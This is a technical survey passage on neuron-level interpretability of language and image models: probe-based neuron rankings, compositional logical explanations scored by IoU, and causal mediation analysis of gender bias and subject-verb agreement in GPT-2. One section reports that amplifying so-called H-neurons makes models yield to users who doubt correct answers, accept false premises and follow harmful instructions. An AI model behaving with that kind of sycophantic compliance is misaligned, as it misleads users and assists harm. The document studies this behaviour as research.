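In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, XLNet (a transformer of the same size), ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined the outputs of all layers into one long vector, which has 9,984 dimensions for BERT, and trained a single probe on it. They looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons on which a new probe scored within half a point of the full probe.

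In BERT, 400 neurons (4 percent of the total) were enough to predict parts of speech with 95.86 percent accuracy, compared with 96.04 percent using all neurons. Predicting tags that describe a word's syntactic role in the whole sentence required more neurons, 1,500 in BERT and 2,365 (a third of the total) in the transformer version of ELMo.

The ranking also mattered least for syntax. With only the top fifth of BERT's neurons kept and the rest zeroed, the original probe scored 75.13 percent on the syntactic tags, compared with 71.11 percent when a random fifth was kept. For parts of speech, the scores were 90.16 and 28.45 percent. However, Durrani and colleagues had chosen the penalties partly to make the top fifth score much higher than the bottom fifth, so large gaps in this test partly result from that choice.

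Selectivity rose when Durrani and colleagues used fewer neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, it was 14.45 with all neurons and 31.68 with the best 400. They take this as evidence that their selection works, but a probe trained on any smaller set has fewer weights with which to memorise, so a comparison with 400 random neurons would be more informative.

The results on closed classes still held. Interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons in every model, and plural proper nouns needed many. In XLNet each label tended to have its own neurons, but in BERT labels shared neurons. Neurons for parts of speech and word meaning were mostly in the lower layers and those for syntax in the higher ones, except in BERT, where they were spread over all layers.

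Word recognition may also explain some of this layer pattern. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang got slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy from the first layer than from the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help any probe that relies on recognizing words.

### Choosing neurons with a Gaussian probe

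Another drawback of ranking neurons by weight is that it never tests how well a particular set of neurons works together. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, select neurons by performance. They start with the neuron that best predicts the label, then repeatedly add the one that most improves the prediction. Once one of two duplicate neurons is in the set, the other adds nothing, so the search moves on to a neuron with new information.

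With an ordinary probe this is very slow, because every candidate set needs its own training run. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 output dimensions would take roughly 38,400 probes for a single grammatical property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe that they train only once. It models the activations of the words with each label value $v$, such as "past" or "present", as a multivariate Gaussian:

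$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v), \qquad p(v \mid h) \propto p(h \mid v)\, p(v)$$

Here $\mu_v$ contains the average activation of each neuron, and $\Sigma_v$ contains the variances and covariances of the activations. The probe for neurons 3 and 7 alone uses only entries 3 and 7 of $\mu_v$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$, so it needs no retraining.

They tested the final layer of multilingual BERT and the older fastText vectors on 36 languages. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Around 35 dimensions were enough for a typical grammatical property in BERT, and around 10 in fastText. For English, two BERT dimensions largely separated past from present tense.

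They preferred mutual information to accuracy because accuracy can be high simply because one value of the label is common. Mutual information measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. For Latin, the probe reached slightly over 65 percent accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the mutual information was about zero.

The probe's main weakness is that it assumes activations follow a Gaussian distribution. When they don't, it can miss an informative neuron or get worse as neurons are added. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduced a more flexible probe and compared the two on random sets of BERT dimensions. The new probe did better in half of the experiments with 10 dimensions and in 99 percent of those with 250.

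### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Both groups had judged their rankings with the same kind of probe that produced them. Antverg and Belinkov saw two problems with this. First, a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the neurons it receives, so a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good. Second, accuracy shows only that the neurons contain the information, not that the model uses it.

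They compared rankings in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. To the linear and Gaussian rankings they added one that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. For each value $z$ of an attribute, they average the activations of all words with that value to get a vector $q(z)$. A neuron's score is its entry in

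$$r = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q(z) - q(z') \rvert$$

If a neuron averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense ones, it ranks above a neuron that averages 0.5 and 0.4. This ranking takes almost no computation, but it ignores how much the values vary around their averages. A neuron with large, noisy activations can outrank one with smaller activations that separates the tenses perfectly.

Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking in normal and reverse order, along with a random ranking, and used all seven with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. In almost half of the combinations, the results followed the expected order, with every normal ranking beating the random one and the random one beating every reversed one. In most of the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even the worst-ranked neurons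 than the linear probe did with its best. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe beat it even when using neurons from a random or reversed ranking.

Many of the Gaussian probe's wins are due to memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in all 156 combinations. It has far more parameters than the linear probe. For 50 neurons, it fits 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances per label, while the linear probe fits about 50 weights per label. It also won most of the part-of-speech combinations, where many words belong to small closed classes that are easy to memorise.

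Using the same probe with each ranking makes the rankings comparable. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it had only a few neurons, but better with its own when it had many. The Gaussian ranking's greedy search seems to find a few very informative neurons and then miss others. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) responds to this criticism by scoring each method on how well its neurons match those chosen by other methods. No single probe then determines the scores, but methods that share a bias will still choose similar neurons.

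### Changing the neurons

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed activations and looked at the words BERT then predicted. Zeroing neurons had told them little, so they relied on shifting. To turn a word with value $z$ into one with value $z'$, they changed each selected neuron $i$ to

$$h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q(z')_i - q(z)_i\bigr)$$

where $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron towards 0 further down the list. A shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word in a different form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". Predicting "slept" as "and" counts as an error but not as a success. They did this for English, Spanish and French.

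The table shows some of their results at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
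| French number, layer 12 | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| English number, layer 2 | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

The methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order in the probing tests. Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and often needed fewer neurons, while the Gaussian ranking usually came last. This is strong evidence that the neurons most useful to a probe for reading an attribute are not always the ones that change the model's output.

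It is weaker evidence that Probeless is the best ranking. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the averages, and Probeless picks the neurons where that difference is largest. The intervention therefore moves the activations further with Probeless than with the other rankings, which is a version of the problem that Antverg and Belinkov found in the probing tests. The larger shifts would also help explain why Probeless caused more unwanted errors. For Spanish gender in layer 2, 49 percent of predictions were wrong after the shift, 12 points more than the share of successes.

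Probeless's advantage does not hold everywhere either. In XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, it came first in 11 of 24 cases and tied for first in five. On English tense, the linear ranking came first in all three layers of both multilingual models, even though the test favours Probeless.

### Linear probes in recent large models

Researchers still select neurons with linear probes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses an L1 penalty to pick neurons that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, and compares them with random neurons. The chosen neurons are spread over many layers but are highly concentrated in the last.

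Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied false answers in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They sampled answers to trivia questions, labelled them as correct or hallucinated, and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model gave the answer. This contribution is roughly the length of $a_i v_i$ divided by the length of the layer's output. They then fitted a logistic regression to these measurements, with an L1 penalty that set most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they call *H-neurons*, made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

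To control for probe quality, Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on an equal number of random neurons. In Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier detected hallucinations on trivia questions with 82.7 percent accuracy using the selected neurons and 68.4 percent using random ones. The selected neurons mostly also did better on medical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, though in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than random neurons on questions about nonexistent things, at 43.1 against 50.6 percent. Since both sets had the same type of probe, the difference must come from the neurons. But it is easy to outperform a few neurons drawn at random from hundreds of thousands, and doing so doesn't show that the selected neurons are better than other good candidates.

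To test whether the models use the neurons, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant: they accepted false premises more often, gave in more often to users who doubted a correct answer, and followed more harmful instructions. So the neurons do affect behaviour, and the behaviour is broader than the one the probe had learned to detect. Gao and colleagues argue that hallucination is one form of a general tendency to comply.

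*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also tests directly whether the model uses the selected neurons, in this case for grammar. Disabling 5,228 "key" neurons, 1.1 percent of the total, changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases. This measure counts every change in part of speech, including changes caused by general disruption to the model. Antverg and Belinkov had excluded those by requiring the same word in a different form.

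Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-neuron search in two 4-billion-parameter models. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time. They then used probes to select between two and nine of the 348,160 MLP neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, these neurons predicted hallucination very well on medical questions and fairly well on trivia, but not much better than chance on a set of web questions.

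The causal effect was small. Zeroing the nine neurons chosen for trivia lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, and zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for the original claim because the drop was statistically significant. But if the neurons promoted hallucination, one would expect zeroing them to reduce wrong answers, and it increased them.

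They also checked whether the search finds the same neurons each time. Of 22 selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. When they resampled the training data and refitted the probe, the sets of selected neurons overlapped only moderately. When they replaced the L1 penalty with L2, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top neurons, and for the web questions none did. An L1 penalty behaves this way when many neurons are near-duplicates, and neither a random baseline nor an intervention on the chosen neurons can detect this instability.

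## Describing a neuron by a logical formula over labelled concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) takes one neuron at a time and searches a list of labelled concepts for the combination that best matches the inputs on which the neuron is active. This reverses the direction of probing, which starts from a concept and looks for neurons. The method trains no classifier, so it avoids the problem of probes that memorise labels.

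Mu and Andreas built on Network Dissection, a method for image models that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It gives each neuron the single label that fits best, such as "dog". Because one label is often too crude, Mu and Andreas joined labels with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a neuron may respond only to water that isn't blue, or to two unrelated things.

### From activations to a formula

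The first step turns a neuron's activations into an on/off *mask*. The neuron counts as on for every input where its activation exceeds a threshold, and as off for the rest. Each concept has a mask too, which is on wherever the label holds. *Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well two masks match:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of inputs where both are on}}{\text{number of inputs where at least one is on}}$$

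Suppose a neuron fires on 4 of 10 inputs, a concept holds for 5, and 3 inputs are in both sets. The two sets together contain 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 inputs, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3/6, or 0.5. The IoU is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Inputs in neither set don't count, which matters for rare concepts. If a neuron fires on 1 percent of inputs and a concept holds for a different 1 percent, they match on 98 percent of inputs but their IoU is 0.

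The second step combines concepts. In the table, the neuron from the example fires on inputs 1 to 4, and A is the concept that scored 0.5.

| Formula | Inputs where it holds | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0/7 = 0 |
| C | 4, 8 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| A AND NOT B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| (A AND NOT B) OR C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

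Concept B never coincides with the neuron, but it improves the formula because it removes inputs 5 and 6.

With 1,200 concepts, there are roughly 15 billion ways to build a three-concept formula like the last one. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search* with a width of 10. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these with every concept in the list, keeps the ten best new formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. It never goes back to a formula it has dropped.

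### Results on an image model

Mu and Andreas first examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" responded to sports fields other than football fields. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31 percent of them polysemantic.

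Some of the rise in IoU is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones, so the best available score cannot fall. Mu and Andreas also scored the formulas on the same images they had used to find them, which favours long formulas that fit chance patterns in the data.

### Neurons in a model that compares sentences

The language task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). An LSTM turns each sentence into a vector, and a feed-forward classifier compares them. The training data were 570,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus.

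A neuron here is one of the 1,024 units in the classifier's last hidden layer. It has one activation per sentence pair, not one per word, and affects each of the three answers through a single weight. The units use ReLU, so Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. They searched for formulas using 10,000 sentence pairs and analysed only neurons that were active on at least 500 of them.

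The concepts came from the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags. Each word or tag gave two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Four more concepts recorded whether the two sentences shared more than 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent of their distinct words. An extra operator stood for the five words most similar to a given word, so one term could cover a group such as words related to "couch".

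Here are some of the formulas, put into words, with each unit's weights to two of the answers:

| Unit | Formula | IoU | Weight to entailment | Weight to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | "Man" is in the premise but not the hypothesis, or "eating" is in the hypothesis, and in either case "woman" is not in the premise; or "dancing" is in the hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | 0.040 |
| 15 | The hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits", and the premise does not contain "sits" | 0.239 | −0.083 | 0.086 |
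| 39 | "Nobody" is in the hypothesis, and the premise has no "hair", no adverb and no "'s" | 0.465 | −0.117 | 0.047 |
| 473 | The premise has a noun, and the hypothesis has no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" | 0.586 | 0.020 | −0.050 |

Mu and Andreas call unit 870 gender-sensitive. It favours contradiction when the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't. This is a shortcut, because a hypothesis can leave out the man without contradicting the premise. The formula covers only part of what the neuron does. It doesn't hold for one strongly activating pair, with "a guy" in the premise and "a woman" in the hypothesis, because the premise lacks the word "man". The neuron may well respond to a change of gender, but the inventory has no concept for that, only individual words.

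Mu and Andreas describe the function of unit 473 as unclear, even though its IoU is nearly five times that of unit 870. The premises are captions of photographs, and nearly all of them contain a noun, so unit 473's formula holds for most pairs. A formula that holds for every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. If unit 473 fires on about 59 percent of pairs, a formula that is almost always true will have an IoU of about 0.59, whatever the neuron responds to.

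The most informative part of the formula is probably the list of excluded words. "Sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset, and unit 473 has a negative weight to contradiction, so the unit may respond to the absence of obvious signs of contradiction. One would have to compare a formula's IoU with that of the always-true formula to tell whether it captures something specific.

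Single labels have the same weakness. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept per neuron, "the premise contains a singular noun" was the best label for 17 neurons, and "the hypothesis contains a singular noun" for another 14. With up to five concepts, 96 percent of the formulas belonged to only one neuron. They take this as a sign that neurons are specialised, but with so many possible formulas, small differences between similar neurons would also be enough to give them different formulas.

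### Easily described neurons and wrong answers

Mu and Andreas then measured the model's accuracy on the inputs where each neuron was active. In the image model, accuracy was higher when neurons with a high IoU were active (r = 0.31). In the language model, accuracy was lower when the neurons that were easiest to describe were active (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts).

They attribute the difference to the kind of concept in each inventory. Objects such as beds and sinks help to identify a scene, but deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes more than detecting a few words. If a short formula over words summarises a neuron well, the neuron probably reflects a shortcut in the training data, such as "hypotheses about sleeping are usually contradictions". This would also explain why the negative correlation was clearer with shorter formulas.

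The explanation is plausible, and unit 870 fits it, but how often a neuron fires could also affect the correlation. Neurons that fire on most pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is nearly always true, and the model's accuracy on those pairs must be close to its overall accuracy. If neurons that fire less often do so on easier pairs, the correlation would be negative even without shortcuts.

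### Using the formulas to fool the model

If a formula is right, it should help to predict mistakes. Mu and Andreas edited sentences by hand to fit the formulas and called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples. They show four for the language model:

| Unit | Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
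| 133 (words related to "couch") | Add "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women sitting around a table | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
| 15 | Remove from the premise that a woman is reaching into a golf hole; the hypothesis is that she is sitting | Contradiction → neutral | Contradiction, unchanged |
| 941 ("inside", "indoors") | Two people sit in a pool instead of a station; the hypothesis is that they are inside | Entailment → neutral | Entailment, unchanged |

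They give no success rate over a larger set of edits, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from the weights. Each additional unit of activation in unit 39 lowers the score for entailment by 0.117 and raises the score for contradiction by 0.047, a relative shift of 0.164. At an activation of 10, the shift would be 1.64, which multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by $e^{1.64}$, or about 5. For unit 133, the same calculation gives a factor of about 8. Neurons in the published examples often reach activations of 20 to 45, so a single neuron could easily change an answer.

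Adding "nobody" doesn't show that unit 39 changed the answer, because the word can also alter the activations of the other 1,023 neurons. To isolate unit 39, the researchers would have had to add the word while holding that neuron's activation at its old value. The last two examples are weaker evidence still, because the model's answer stayed the same, as it would in any model that ignored the edited words. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

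### The choice of threshold and labels

Mu and Andreas set the threshold at zero for the language model, so an activation of 0.1 counted as much as one of 40. For the image model, they counted only the top 0.5 percent of each neuron's activations.

This choice can change which formula scores highest. Suppose that, in the ten-input example, inputs 1 and 2 activate the neuron strongly and inputs 3 and 4 only weakly. With a threshold between the two levels, the neuron counts as on only for inputs 1 and 2. The score of the longest formula, (A AND NOT B) OR C, then falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while A AND NOT B scores 0.67.

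The threshold also limits how high the score can go. If a neuron is on for 0.5 percent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept. Scores from the image model and the language model are therefore not comparable.

The available labels restrict the answer even more. One image neuron received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but when Mu and Andreas looked at the pictures, they saw that it responded to vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. For 28 of the 88 neurons they judged meaningful, the concepts in the formula shared a visual pattern but the words had no obvious connection. Anyone who read only the formulas would probably have called these neurons polysemantic.

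The concept inventory for the language model leaves out word order. For example, the premise "the dog chases the man" entails the hypothesis "the dog chases the man" but not "the man chases the dog". Every concept in the inventory has the same value for both premise-hypothesis pairs, so no formula can describe a neuron that responds differently to them.

Shafran and colleagues' objection applies directly here, since Mu and Andreas chose the concepts in advance and scored one neuron at a time. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect concepts spread over several neurons. Still, the neuron for vertical rails shows that a formula can help people find a concept that was not on the list, provided they also look at the inputs.

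### Lower activation ranges

The top 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations may not be representative of the rest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range.

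Five searches per neuron would have taken hours, so they calculated an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU and skipped any formula whose estimate was too low for it to be the best. In a test on 100 neurons, this reduced the number of formulas they had to score exactly from about 39,700 to 129 per neuron, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

In ResNet-18, 93 percent of the formulas for the lowest range were vague, such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37 percent in the second range and almost none in the top three. Untrained networks produced vague formulas in every range, so the search seems to produce them when the activations have little to do with the labels. Yet the mean IoU was higher in the lowest range (0.27) than in the highest (0.09), which is further evidence that a high IoU need not mean a specific description.

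La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with the 31 percent Mu and Andreas had found at the highest activations. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. The two percentages were measured differently, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as non-polysemantic only if its formulas for all five activation ranges were related. They describe their judgement as subjective and the figures as an indication.

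These networks were all image models. Language models also have polysemantic neurons whose meaning varies with activation level, but researchers have mostly described them in free text rather than with formulas.

### How often beam search misses the best formula

Nobody knew how close the formulas from beam search were to the best possible ones, because checking every combination of concepts took too long. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces a way to find the best formula without scoring every candidate.

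For each partial formula, their program calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU it could reach by adding concepts. If one partial formula is certain to reach 0.07 and another cannot exceed 0.06, the program discards the second and every formula that would extend it. It continues with the most promising candidate until no remaining candidate could beat the best formula found.

They compared the results with beam search of width 5 and formulas of up to three concepts, using the neurons in one layer of each of three image networks. The images had overlapping labels, so one pixel could be labelled both "white" and "table".

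| Network | Neurons for which beam search missed the best formula | Mean IoU where the formulas differed: beam search | Mean IoU where the formulas differed: best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These percentages include some ties, where both formulas had the same IoU but joined the concepts differently. Without them, the figure for DenseNet-161 would be about 28 percent. Mu and Andreas used a beam twice as wide, so their search may have missed fewer.

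Optimal formulas score only slightly higher in IoU than those found by beam search, but they can mean different things. For one neuron, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", had an IoU of 0.040 and didn't require the sink to be white. When descriptions this different score almost the same, the data give little reason to prefer one, even if it is the exact optimum.

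La Rosa and Gilpin tested only image networks and left transformers for later work. They expect their program to be slower on the sentence pairs of Mu and Andreas, because its limits are tightest for inputs with only one label and a sentence pair always has many.

### IoU in language transformers

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* tests IoU on transformers, though without formulas, by using it to rank the 768 output dimensions of layers in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R for a given concept, such as a part of speech. In BERT, the neurons IoU picks overlap by at most 30 percent with those Probeless picks, although both methods work directly with activations. IoU's average overlap with the other methods was 0.156, compared with 0.269 for Probeless and 0.021 for a random ranking.

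One possible reason is that IoU favours neurons that exceed the threshold on almost any word. If half the words in a sample are nouns, a neuron that is on for every word scores 0.5. A neuron that is on for 40 percent of the nouns and no other words scores 0.4, although it is far more specific to nouns.

### Testing descriptions on new inputs

A description should also hold for inputs that were not used to find it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests this with generated images. If a method describes a neuron as "submarine", *CoSy* generates pictures of submarines and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary control images do.

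They use two scores. The AUC is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image, so a useless description scores about 0.5. The other score is the difference between the mean activations for the generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation for the control images. For output neurons, whose correct labels are known, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the right label and between 0.44 and 0.49 with random labels.

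In hidden layers, MILAN, which writes free-text descriptions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, close to chance. INVERT, a relative of Mu and Andreas's method that searches for the formula with the highest AUC, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, though Kopf and colleagues note that a test based on AUC may favour it. Their benchmark limited INVERT to single concepts and left out Mu and Andreas's formulas, so it doesn't test how well longer formulas generalise to new images. It also covers only image models.

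*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses two checks to show that the scores themselves have a flaw. The first check randomly removes half the labels from a neuron's correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels to the correct concept until it is twice as large, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases.

Removing labels lowered IoU for 94 percent of neurons, and adding labels lowered it for almost all. The two scores in CoSy, AUC and difference in means, handled broad concepts well, but removing labels lowered AUC for only 53 percent of neurons and difference in means for only 60 percent. For example, if a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of dalmatians activate it as strongly as pictures of other dogs, so "dalmatian" gets about the same AUC and difference in means as "dog".

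Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on image and language models, and IoU was one of only five to pass both checks. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. They also used neurons with known functions to measure how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On this test, where 1 is perfect, IoU reached 0.81 and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels reached 0.88. They attribute the gap to the on/off mask, which discards how strongly a neuron fires and needs a threshold that rarely suits every neuron.

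None of these scores measures whether the model uses the neuron for the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adds a causal test for free-text descriptions of MLP neurons in a language model. To pass, the neurons whose descriptions best match a concept must affect the model's behaviour on that concept more than an equal number of random neurons do. One could apply the same test to Mu and Andreas's formulas, with the always-true formula as a second baseline.

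## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a neuron

A description can fit a neuron's activations closely even if the neuron has no influence on the model's output. Causal mediation analysis measures that influence. Researchers replace one word of a prompt, measure how much the prediction changes, and work out how much of that change passes through a particular neuron.

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease then passes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a *mediator*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons as mediators between a prompt and a language model's prediction. Researchers can run a model on two versions of the same prompt, whereas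 medical researchers cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take the prompt "The nurse said that". For a prompt $u$, Vig and colleagues measured the ratio

$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid u)}{P(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the model expects "she". Let $u'$ be the same prompt with "man" in place of "nurse". The *total effect* is the relative change in the ratio when the word changes:

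$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y(u')}{y(u)} - 1$$

The *indirect effect* of a neuron takes two runs. In the first, the model processes the changed prompt $u'$, and the researchers record the neuron's activation, $z(u')$. In the second, the model processes the original prompt, but the researchers overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded value. Everything the model computes afterwards responds to the new value as usual. The *direct effect* is the reverse: the model processes the changed prompt while the neuron keeps its original value, $z(u)$. Writing the neuron's imposed value after the prompt, the two effects are

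$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{y(u, z(u'))}{y(u)} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \frac{y(u', z(u))}{y(u)} - 1$$

The N stands for "natural", because the neuron only ever receives values that a real prompt produces. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.20 | |
| man | man | 4.00 | total: 4.00/0.20 − 1 = 19 |
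| nurse | man | 0.26 | indirect: 0.26/0.20 − 1 = 0.3 |
| man | nurse | 3.08 | direct: 3.08/0.20 − 1 = 14.4 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 14.7, but the total effect is 19. The two would be equal only if the neuron's new value changed the ratio by the same amount in both prompts. Here it adds 0.06 to the ratio in the "nurse" prompt and 0.92 in the "man" prompt.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

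Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 on 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". In this study, a neuron is one dimension of the profession word's vector, either in its embedding (layer 0) or in the output of a later layer.

The average total effect was between 97 and 225, depending on the size of the model. It was only 0.12 in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the effect comes from training. However, the effect doesn't measure only bias, because "man" differs from "nurse" in more than gender. A neuron that responds to medical jobs could also have an indirect effect.

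In GPT-2 small, changing the 4 percent of neurons with the largest indirect effects was enough to match the total effect. Of these neurons, 57 percent were in layers 0 and 1. The effect is less concentrated than these figures suggest, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as replacing the word. Changing all 768 neurons of layer 0, or 7.7 percent of the 9,984 in total, must therefore produce the full effect, and the experiment shows that changing about half that number is enough.

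The concentration in the lowest layers was also partly specific to GPT-2. In most of the other five models, the effects declined gradually across layers instead of dropping sharply after the embeddings.

### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the grammatical number of the subject, for example from "athlete" to "athletes", and measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. This change is cleaner than the one from "nurse" to "man" because little besides grammatical number differs. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and tested XLNet, five sizes of GPT-2, and Transformer-XL, a transformer that can use longer contexts.

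When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. These figures are high because the total effect multiplies two preferences, one for the singular verb after a singular subject and one for the plural verb after a plural subject. A model that favoured the right form by 50 to 1 in both cases would have a total effect of 2,499. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. Adverbs between the subject and the verb increased the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while phrases containing another noun reduced it.

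Finlayson and colleagues then averaged the indirect effects of the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects grew towards the top layer when the verb came right after the subject. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers take this as a sign that the models have one agreement mechanism for short distances and another for long ones, like the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

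Part of the difference may come from where the researchers intervened. If they changed neurons only at the noun, as in the gender study, a change in the top layer could affect the prediction only when the noun was the last word, because no attention layer would be left to carry the change to another position. XLNet makes its predictions at a separate position, and in XLNet the effects fell to zero for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute XLNet's single pattern to its training on many word orders.

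However, this cannot be the whole explanation. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) found two patterns in BERT as well, in several languages, even though BERT also predicts at a separate position.

### Do different sentences use the same neurons?

Finlayson and colleagues compared the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer across different structures to find out whether the same neurons handle agreement in each. Two random selections of that size would share about 5 percent of their neurons. The researchers also calculated how similar the structures should be according to seven features, such as the number of words between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause.

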